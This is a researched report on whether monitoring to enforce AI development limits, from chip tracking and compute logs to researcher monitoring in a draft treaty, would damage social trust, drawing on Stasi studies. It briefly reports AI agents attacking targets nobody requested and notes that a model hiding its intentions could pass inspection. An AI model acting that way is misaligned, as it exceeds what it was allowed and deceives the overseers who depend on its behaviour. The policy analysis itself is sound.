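# Would Surveillance to Enforce AI Restrictions Do Lasting Damage to Social Trust?

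## What the question means: trust, surveillance and AI computing power

Any legal limit on the development of artificial intelligence (AI) needs some way to check that developers comply. The checks under discussion range from registers of specialised chips to the monitoring of individual researchers. All of them are surveillance in the broad sense of systematically collecting information about people or organisations in order to control or influence what they do. Critics fear that enforcement would grow into a police state, and that people would go on distrusting each other and their governments long after the restrictions ended. Supporters reply that inspecting a data centre does society no more harm than inspecting a nuclear plant. Part of this disagreement is empirical. Economists and historians have studied how secret policing affected trust in several countries, and their findings apply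 to some forms of AI monitoring much more closely than to others.

### Why the question arose in 2026

In July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,386 signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They added that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", where the frontier means the most capable models of the day. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

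Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and pointed out that Washington had already restricted particular models through export controls, which had led Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to suspend two models for several weeks. Ilya Sutskever, a signer who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, wrote that pacing has to be international and done well, because "a bad implementation can make things worse."

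In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing AI development because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies to agree on limits, and governments to seek coordination with authoritarian states. He called the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to pacing, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

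By late November, Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) named five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a pace for the industry as a whole. He still rejected a halt to development as infeasible and undesirable. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), he would let the government block releases and even internal training runs, under a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. He argues that compulsion is needed because one defecting company is enough to put the public at risk.

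The political outcome is uncertain. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported on 2 December that the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September and that no new law had followed. They also reported that David Sacks, a presidential adviser, objects to the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules with fixed costs that only large firms can absorb. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but one academic whom Stanton interviewed expects the president to veto whatever they pass. Public opinion leans towards restraint. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites an autumn poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

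### Trust and how researchers measure it

Social trust, also called generalised or interpersonal trust by researchers, is the belief that you can rely on most people, including strangers. It differs from trust in a spouse or an old colleague, which comes from knowing them. Institutional trust is confidence in government, courts, police, political parties and other public bodies. Civic participation is behaviour such as voting, volunteering, joining associations and taking part in politics.

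Surveillance may affect these differently. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, the economists Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) studied the Stasi, the secret police of communist East Germany. They expected repression of any kind to lower trust in institutions. They also looked for damage to trust between people, because the Stasi recruited informers who secretly reported on friends and colleagues.

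The usual measure of social trust is a survey question from the middle of the twentieth century, which asks whether "most people can be trusted" or whether one cannot be too careful in dealing with people. Pollsters have asked it in around a hundred countries, which allows comparisons over long periods, but the wording has known defects. A prudent person might agree with both answers, because being careful is not the opposite of trusting. Respondents also interpret "most people" differently. Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel compared 51 countries in 2011 and found that many respondents in China and some of its neighbours took it to mean people they already knew. Surveillance adds another problem, because people who suspect that the interviewer reports to the state will adjust their answers. Surveys conducted inside a police state are therefore weak evidence about trust, and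 interviews after the regime has fallen are better.

Some experimenters measure trust with money instead of survey questions. In the trust game, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995, one player receives ten dollars and may send any part of it to an anonymous stranger. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the stranger decides how much to return. The amount sent is used to measure trust, and the amount returned to measure trustworthiness. However, the stakes are low, the players are often students, and a generous person or a gambler may send a lot without trusting anybody. The game and the survey question also don't measure quite the same thing. In a 2000 study of Harvard students by Edward Glaeser and colleagues, survey answers were better at predicting how much people returned than how much they sent.

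Officials count turnout in each district, so it doesn't depend on what people tell an interviewer. But it also changes for reasons unrelated to trust, such as a close race or compulsory voting, and under a dictatorship it may be meaningless. East Germany's rulers, for example, regularly announced figures close to 99 per cent. Volunteering is harder to count because surveys tend to miss informal help, such as driving a neighbour to hospital. It also depends as much on free time as on public spirit. Because each measure has different flaws, a finding deserves more weight when several measures move together. Lichter and colleagues therefore use both survey answers about trust and the intention to vote and official turnout records.

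Economists care about trust because most exchange involves some risk of being cheated, and people who expect honesty spend less on lawyers, guards and guarantees. In 1997, Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer compared 29 market economies and found that annual growth was about 0.8 percentage points higher where the share of people who said that most people can be trusted was ten points higher. This correlation does not show whether trust causes growth, because prosperity and honest courts may themselves make people trusting. More trust is not always better, and Lichter and colleagues cite work in which people with too much of it also did worse economically. They use "civic capital" for the shared beliefs that help a group overcome the free-rider problem, in which each member gains by leaving the common work to others. The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in 1993 that Italy's regional governments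 worked better where citizens had a long habit of joining associations and following public affairs.

### What would count as lasting damage

People who think they are being watched may avoid lawful speech, searches or meetings, a reaction known as the chilling effect. This effect can be serious and still end when the surveillance does. Damage is lasting if researchers can still measure it after the surveillance has ended, or if it has passed to people who never lived under it. The second test is harder to meet because something must carry the damage from one generation to the next, such as parents teaching their children to keep quiet, or a town's clubs closing and never reopening. Persistence studies look for such lasting effects by linking events decades or centuries ago to differences between places or people today.

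Both tests assume that the surveillance ends. Nuclear inspection has no end date, and an inspection regime for AI might not have one either, in which case there would be no aftermath. For a permanent system, the effect on trust while it runs matters as much as any legacy, and fallen regimes provide only indirect evidence of that effect.

### Reading the evidence: effect sizes and natural experiments

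Studies of trust use different scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit, the standard deviation, which measures how far individuals typically lie from the average. If 40 of every 100 adults in a county say that most people can be trusted, and each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0, the standard deviation is about 0.49. If surveillance lowered trust by 0.1 standard deviations, the average would fall by about 0.05, and about 35 adults in 100 would say yes. Social scientists usually consider an effect of this size small, but across a whole country it would amount to a great many people.

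Lichter and colleagues report an effect of this size. They found that an increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers lowered trust by 0.1 standard deviations. That increase equals a little over a third of the average density, so the estimate compares counties under heavier surveillance with counties under lighter surveillance, not with counties under none.

A gap in trust between two counties is weak evidence by itself that informers reduced trust, because the secret police may have recruited more of them where people were already suspicious. Researchers can't assign informers to towns at random, so they look for a natural experiment, in which some outside circumstance exposes otherwise similar people to more or less of the thing under study. Suppose the county with 40 trusting adults in 100 and the county with 35 are neighbours, separated by an administrative line that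 officials drew for reasons unrelated to trust, and the secret police happened to recruit far more heavily on one side. The five-point gap would then be reasonable evidence of the informers' effect on trust.

The argument fails if something else, such as school quality, also changes at the line, or if distrustful people later moved across it. East Germany suits the method unusually well because the Stasi's district offices ran their own territories while the central government decided almost everything else.

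### Why regulators look at computing power

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It can be measured in operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, in number of chips, or in hours of chip use. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions, and the largest training runs take around 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, while ten thousand such chips working together would need a little under four months. Training a very large model therefore requires many connected chips, along with the electricity and cooling to keep them running.

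Governments find computing power attractive as a point of control because chips are physical objects that a regulator can count. An algorithm is harder to control because one person can carry it out of a building in their head. Few firms can make the chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and a handful of designers, led by Nvidia, sell most of the chips AI companies buy. A government can track chips from factory to data centre without learning anything about citizens' private lives. It can also set a compute threshold, an amount above which a developer must report a training run, submit to inspection or stop. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations.

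Compute, however, is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. As algorithms improve, developers can get more ability out of the same number of operations, so increasingly capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. AI companies have begun to discuss a more direct measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, considers a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a score for how well a raw model predicts text. This score leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Outsiders also cannot determine the score by inspecting a building or a shipment of chips.

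Enforcing the rules that company leaders now propose could also extend monitoring from hardware to named people at their jobs, which could harm trust. VandeHei and Allen describe Amodei's waiting period as 60 to 90 days in which a company could not use a new model to develop the next one. Counting chips would not show whether engineers complied, since the same chips can serve customers or do research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies log every job that runs on their machines, and their sample log lists the user alongside chip type and hours. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who could question employees about their work, as inspectors do at nuclear plants and banks.

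## What AI monitoring proposals would watch, from chips to people

Proposals for monitoring AI development would watch different things, at five levels: (1) tracking chips, (2) company reporting, (3) inspecting data centres, (4) monitoring researchers and (5) monitoring the general population. A single proposal can cover several levels. The effect on trust depends heavily on administrative details, such as whose name goes into the record, who keeps it and whether the people concerned know it exists. Legal status also matters, because some of these measures are already in force and others are only drafts that no government has signed.

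### Level 1: tracking chips

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Lawmakers designed the current tracking plans to stop this smuggling. A government that wanted to cap AI training would also need to know where chips are, because it couldn't otherwise check what they are doing.

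In *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared ways regulators could track chips, including physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory software and several electronic location methods. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based location verification passed.

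In ping-based verification, a chip exchanges a signal with a server at a known position, and the operator times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of two milliseconds means that the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. Timings from several servers narrow the area. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to detect that a chip sold to Malaysia is in China, but it would not identify the building or the person using the chip.

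The CSET team simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pinging. The team still wants inspectors to follow up leads, and it warns that location checks have serious shortcomings that policymakers have paid too little attention to. The system also needs a register of where each chip is supposed to be. CSET would make one body responsible for that record even when a chip changes hands several times. To avoid conflicts of interest, a third party would run the servers, with certification from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

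No US law requires location checks on chips yet, but Congress is close to passing one. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on exported advanced chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains that companies could comply through facility inspections, their own attestations or location pings. The department would decide which of these to accept. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, whereas nuclear inspectors arrive at random or at very short notice.

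The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says staff from Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him the company could do it.

By August the Senate had put the act and two other chip bills into its version of the annual defence bill (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House bill, would have the Commerce Department begin by assessing possible mechanisms in consultation with the public. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed the three bills on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the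 sponsors needed. Negotiators had not released a final text as of 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law.

On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, but it has not given a start date. Neoclouds are cloud firms that buy Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, and rent out time on them. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites after delivery. The software uses signal delays and technical readings from the servers to check whether a chip is where it should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers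 to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

Chip owners know about all of these checks, because they install the software and let the inspectors in. Export enforcement as a whole is less open, because BIS also relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence reports and industry tips. A firm may therefore come under suspicion without knowing why.

### Level 2: company reporting

A chip can be in its declared location and still do work that a government wants to prevent. Chinese companies, for example, could rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres without importing any. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule to stop this. The rule took effect immediately, with 60 days for public comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries (factories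 that make chips to other firms' designs) to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks on who indirectly owns or controls them.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) puts the limit at 12 million points of processing performance. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip, which researchers often use as a unit of computing power, scores about 4,700 points, so the limit equals roughly 2,500 H100s.

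The rule covers corporate information, such as ownership, location and volume of use. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. A data centre relying on this exemption would have to know something about what its customer was computing, as well as who the customer was.

The checks burden honest firms. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced a new layer of compliance. Rudometkin supports extra safeguards but worries about "vilifying an entire region".

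Some of the reporting is between private companies. Faisal relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Nvidia now asks neoclouds for a list of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates chips. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement, so the listed customers may not know that Nvidia has their names.

Some laws also require reporting on AI models themselves. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10^25 operations or the developer learns that it will. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

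The log of computing jobs that Dean and Larsen proposed on 17 November would go much further. Each AI company would keep its own log and sort its jobs into research and development, customers' use of its models, its own internal use, and monitoring for misuse. The entry for a research job would include the name of the job's owner, the code and datasets, and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. In their illustration, a user called "mchen" runs a training script for 96,000 GPU-hours. A reader of the log could follow one researcher's work in detail.

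The log would also cover the public. When a customer uses a model, the user field would hold an API key or login token linked to an account, and the data field would record how many tokens (fragments of words) the model processed. The company would also keep a transcript unless the customer had a zero-retention agreement, under which the provider stores nothing. Companies already hold much of this information for billing and for training their models. The proposal would gather it in a single database meant to show outsiders how the company uses its machines.

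Outsiders would see very little of that database. Dean and Larsen suggest that each company publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, showing the share of computing power used for each purpose. In one example, 64 per cent goes to capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more able, 19 per cent goes to serving customers and 7 per cent sits idle. The company would also give an estimated error rate and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capabilities research. A third-party auditor would verify the summary. The auditor would need to see some of the underlying records, so the privacy of researchers and customers would depend on how much of the database the auditor could open. Dean and Larsen want companies to include these summaries first in their SB 53 frameworks, and later in financial disclosures or another channel where false statements carry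 real liability.

### Level 3: inspecting data centres

Government officials and company staff already visit data centres to check that exported chips are there. Inspectors enforcing an agreement to limit training would have a harder job, because they would have to find out what the chips were doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of such an agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Under the draft, monitors would first determine whether chips were running existing models or training new ones.

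Engineers have suggested putting devices on the network cables to record a sample of what enters and leaves the chips. Inspectors could then repeat some of the work on machines they trust and compare the results with what the operator had declared. Cameras and tamper-evident seals, which nuclear inspectors leave in place between visits, could show whether anyone had moved or rewired the hardware. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* outlines a system that operators could add to existing data centres, and that would let rival states check on each other while keeping their data private. Cankaya, who also works at MIRI, calls the design a working draft and asks specialists to point out errors.

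Few people work in a data centre, so the cameras would mostly film technicians and guards. The recorded network traffic is more sensitive, because the machines that train models may also be answering questions from the public. Without privacy protections, a sample of the traffic could contain people's conversations.

Two AI companies already allow inspection by outside evaluators, who work in their offices alongside staff. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, much the same access as employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

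OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Embedded evaluators fall between inspecting sites and monitoring researchers. They evaluate the company and its models, but with an employee's access they will also see what individual colleagues are working on. The staff know they are there, and the public can read their findings. Both companies volunteered for this arrangement, but the law Amodei wants would make it compulsory.

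Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model, including its source code, through its programming interface or other technical means, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The article does not provide for cameras in data centres or for tracking a company's staff.

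### Level 4: monitoring researchers

MIRI's draft treaty is the most detailed proposal for monitoring the people who do AI research. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its governing Executive Council. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The 10^24 limit is a tenth of the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk, and less than a hundredth of what the largest training runs use. It would have outlawed training several well-known models whose weights anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The treaty would still let people use existing models.

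The treaty would also require monitoring of any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. A standard server holds eight such chips, so nobody could run more than two full servers outside the system. Sixteen H100s running continuously perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24. The limit would therefore leave individuals and small laboratories free to experiment, but many university departments would have to register their machines.

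Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, electricity consumption data and on-demand inspections to find chips already in use. They would also use intelligence agencies, the police and whistleblowers, and some of this work is secret by nature.

Thresholds and registers do not cover better algorithms, so the treaty would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. The current version of *Article IX* on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares sets out how governments would enforce the ban.

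Each country would create or empower a domestic agency to stay in contact with researchers in fields adjacent to the banned ones and tell them what the ban covers. The agency could punish violations in proportion to their severity. It would also run a secure channel for researchers to report banned discoveries they made by accident, and pass those reports to the treaty's research-control division.

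That division would develop its own methods of verification. The article suggests three but does not limit the division to them. Officials could interview people who used to work on banned topics or who now work in adjacent areas, and could monitor the same people's "employment status and whereabouts". They could also place auditors permanently in high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies or projects that are hard to tell apart from banned research. Officials would compile their findings into reports for the Executive Council and keep as much sensitive information as possible confidential, to protect individuals as well as states.

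Researchers would know about the interviews and the auditors. The article leaves open whether they would know that someone was tracking their movements, how long the tracking would last and whether they could appeal it. The number of people the monitoring would affect is also unclear. A note to the treaty cites David Luan, who ran an AI laboratory at Amazon and said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing power to develop a frontier model. But the monitoring would extend to people in adjacent areas, and tens of thousands of researchers work on machine learning.

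The notes also contain two contrasting precedents. One is the International Science and Technology Center, which grew out of the American programme of the 1990s to secure weapons of mass destruction in the former Soviet Union. It paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, which let governments know where those scientists were. The other is the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court. The notes suggest that countries might extend its concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

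No country has adopted the treaty, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for it does not yet exist. They acknowledge that it would create some risk of authoritarianism but consider it smaller than the risk on the present course.

### Level 5: monitoring the general population

None of these proposals would watch everybody. The best-known description of a system that would is a thought experiment in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. Ordinary policing could not protect such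 a world, because a single person out of billions could destroy a city.

Bostrom then describes a system that adequate protection might require, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones that upload encrypted video and sound to the cloud. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an official at a monitoring station, who can speak to the wearer or send the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have other sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Software and human supervisors watch the officials.

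People would know they were being recorded, since everyone would wear the device. Bostrom presents the scenario as an extreme case, to show how much prevention a black ball might require, and warns that such powers could also serve a tyranny. Advanced AI features mainly as the tool that makes it possible to analyse so much video. The same logic would apply to AI development only if individuals could build catastrophically dangerous systems on home equipment, which depends partly on how quickly training becomes cheaper.

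The table sets out the five levels as they stood in December 2026.

| Level | What the monitors collect | About whom | Who collects it | Open or secret | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tracking chips | Location, signal delays, intended site | Firms that hold exported chips | Nvidia; in CSET's plan, a certified third party | Open to the chip's owner, but export officials also use intelligence | Practice for over 100,000 Nvidia chips; US law pending |
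| 2. Company reporting | Customers' ownership and needs; in Dean and Larsen's scheme, details of every computing job | Cloud customers; in the scheme, also researchers and the public | Data centres, exporters, Nvidia; in the scheme, AI companies and an auditor | US rule is public; Nvidia has not published its demand for customer lists | Customer checks are US law; the log is a proposal |
| 3. Inspecting data centres | What chips compute, how models behave, who handles the hardware | AI companies and, indirectly, their staff and users | Inspectors, outside evaluators, European Commission | Open to the company | EU evaluation powers are law; embedded evaluators are voluntary practice; cameras and verification hardware are proposals |
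| 4. Monitoring researchers | Interviews, employment, whereabouts | Past researchers on banned topics and current ones in adjacent fields | National agencies and an international body | Interviews and audits open; tracking unspecified; reports largely confidential | Proposal (*Article IX*) |
| 5. Monitoring the general population | Continuous sound and video | Everyone | The state, with AI analysis | Open | Thought experiment |

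## Three views on whether enforcement would damage trust

People disagree about what a register of chips would lead to. Hardly anyone thinks the register by itself would make neighbours suspicious of each other, but critics expect it to lead to a police state, while supporters expect something like the rules for addictive medicines or reactor fuel. Engineers who work on verification tend to think either could happen, depending on how governments build the system and who controls it.

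### Lasting limits lead to a police state

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, made the fullest case for this view in 2023. He argued that a pause in AI development would probably outlast its planned end, and that training a powerful system would keep getting cheaper while the ban lasted. Any country that broke the ban could become immensely rich, so only something like a world government could enforce it. That government would have to monitor ordinary computers and the people using them, and the distrust and corruption that developed under it might persist after the ban ended.

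Barnett put the chance at between 10 and 50 per cent that societies would adopt open-ended restrictions that delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. He thought governments would find such restrictions hard to lift because a system that hides its intentions would look safe when examined, so no company could prove that its system was safe. He also pointed to Germany, where a three-month nuclear moratorium after the 2011 Fukushima accident became part of a plan to close every reactor.

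The argument depends most on falling costs. Barnett reasoned from an estimate of the human brain's computing that developers might eventually train a human-level system with about 10^24 operations, which cost around a million dollars in 2023. The price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945, and the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in computer vision had halved roughly every nine months. If both trends continued, the cost of a given ability would fall about threefold a year and more than a hundred-thousandfold in a decade. Barnett estimated that even if an international ban raised the price of chips tenfold, a decade of hardware progress alone could cancel the increase.

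Scher and colleagues at MIRI later set the threshold for banned training runs at the same 10^24 operations. On Barnett's figures, a human-level system might one day fit just inside the limit of the strictest proposed treaty, but only after years of the algorithmic research that the treaty would forbid. Barnett worried most about enforcing that ban on research. Engineers find better algorithms through small experiments and share them in papers, so he thought stopping them would require police to suppress what people normally regard as free speech.

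He used tax havens to support the claim about world government. Governments have tried repeatedly to agree on a minimum tax on capital, but havens survive because each one profits from staying outside the agreement. The reward for defecting from an AI ban could be far larger. Countries that refused to join might also have to be forced, possibly by war.

Barnett's evidence for lasting distrust is East Germany. He wrote that the political cultures of the two halves of Germany had differed little before the division, and that eastern Germans were still much more likely to vote for socialist politicians decades after it ended. This suggests that a regime can have a lasting effect on political opinion. It is weaker evidence about trust, because people can vote for socialists and still trust their neighbours, and forty years of communist schools and workplaces could have shifted votes even without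 secret police.

He thought a police state would plausibly be necessary only to sustain a pause for more than a few decades. He did not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting a police state, and he agreed that it would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a moratorium in the same 2023 debate, saw dangers whether or not governments achieved a worldwide ban. She thought they probably never would, because each could gain by refusing to sign or by cheating, and a partial ban would drive research to countries with looser rules. If they did, she argued, the institutions enforcing it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny, which she counts as an existential catastrophe in itself. She deferred to Barnett for the argument about tyranny, but added that few proposals would stop hardware research. At the pace of 2006 to 2021, hardware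 improvements would make AI systems run 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty, making enforcement harder every year.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that oversight could keep expanding without tyrannical intent or a catastrophe. Regulators who wanted to control AI systems of a given power would have to cover more organisations every year, because the cost of answering a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year (his range is threefold to thirtyfold). At that rate, work that costs 100 million dollars today will cost 100,000 dollars in three years. Regulators could begin with specialised chips and data centres, but other hardware would soon do the same work. No clear line separates AI from other software either, so an agency could end up overseeing most computing. Hanson adds that agencies tend to widen their scope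 even when technology and public opinion do not change.

A regulator might avoid this by watching only the most powerful systems of the day and exempting older ones. Hanson thought that approach would fail if the rules actually held back the leading systems, because more and more companies would then reach the limit and come under regulation.

Bostrom, who devised the freedom tag, now treats the danger as one risk among many. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists fourteen ways a pause could backfire. In one, governments create "a strong control apparatus" to enforce the pause, and the future becomes more totalitarian as a result. He gives no probability for this. In another, a short pause becomes a permanent ban, which he suggests could happen without anybody intending it. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they can wait a few more decades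 for the medical benefits of advanced AI, so each new group may postpone the date again.

Bostrom also compares ways of pausing. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to spend part of its lead on extra safety work, since this requires no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. A worldwide prohibition with good verification could avoid some dangers of a national one, such as pushing AI work into the military, but its enforcement regime might drift towards global totalitarianism. If enforcement were weak, development would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. He mentions a milder option in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres are idle.

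Bostrom's models, which consider only the interests of people now alive, often favour a pause of months or a few years once the most capable systems exist. During a pause that short, dangerous training would have much less time to spread beyond large data centres as costs fall. The police-state argument is therefore strongest against bans that last for decades, and it has little bearing on the 60 to 90 days that Amodei has proposed.

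### Watching large data centres is not watching people

MIRI's case for its treaty begins with the same falling costs. Its premises are that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, that building it still takes large numbers of specialised chips, that governments can find and inspect the buildings that house these chips, and that banning research into better algorithms would keep the required number of chips high.

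The research ban addresses Barnett's point about costs, but it requires governments to monitor researchers as well as buildings. MIRI therefore holds that governments would need to watch a limited number of specialists, and that human survival justifies it. Other supporters of compute limits make the stronger claim that enforcement needn't involve watching people at all.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, defended that claim in 2023 against the charge that compute limits meant a "global surveillance state". He argued that governments can regulate AI chips as they regulate other goods, because the chips' supply chain passes through a few bottlenecks. Tracking the chips would require only the technology that already locates people through their phones. Engineers could design the system to report nothing until it detected an illegal concentration of chips, and officials who wanted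 to search a data centre could apply for a warrant. He thought that anybody alarmed by this should be far more alarmed by what governments already do to privacy.

His one large concession was that some decades from now, ordinary hardware might be good enough to train dangerous systems, and governments would then have to restrict that hardware or let anyone build such systems. Barnett's argument rests on the same possibility, and the two differ mainly about when this will happen and how much it should count today.

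A reader's comment on Mowshowitz's article raised several objections. Yonadav Shavit published the best-known design for private verification in 2023, but he described it as a list of open problems. Developers were also learning to train models on machines connected over the internet, which would defeat a system that watched only data centres. The reader expected governments to respond with more invasive monitoring. The reader also argued that governments might not choose a private method even if one worked, so people should judge the proposal by the version they would probably get. Another worry was that governments would gain the means to decide which artificial minds may exist, when access to those minds could become the most important resource on earth.

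In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, which gave the debate a more concrete proposal to address. The group told Semafor (2026) that it recommends the United States and China cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research. In the scenario, this delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register and accept inspection, companies would publish basic facts about their training runs, and each government would eventually be able to halt the chips in both countries.

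Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, objected that the plan violates the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He accepted that its designers wanted to avoid authoritarianism, but said that good intentions had often led to it in the twentieth century.

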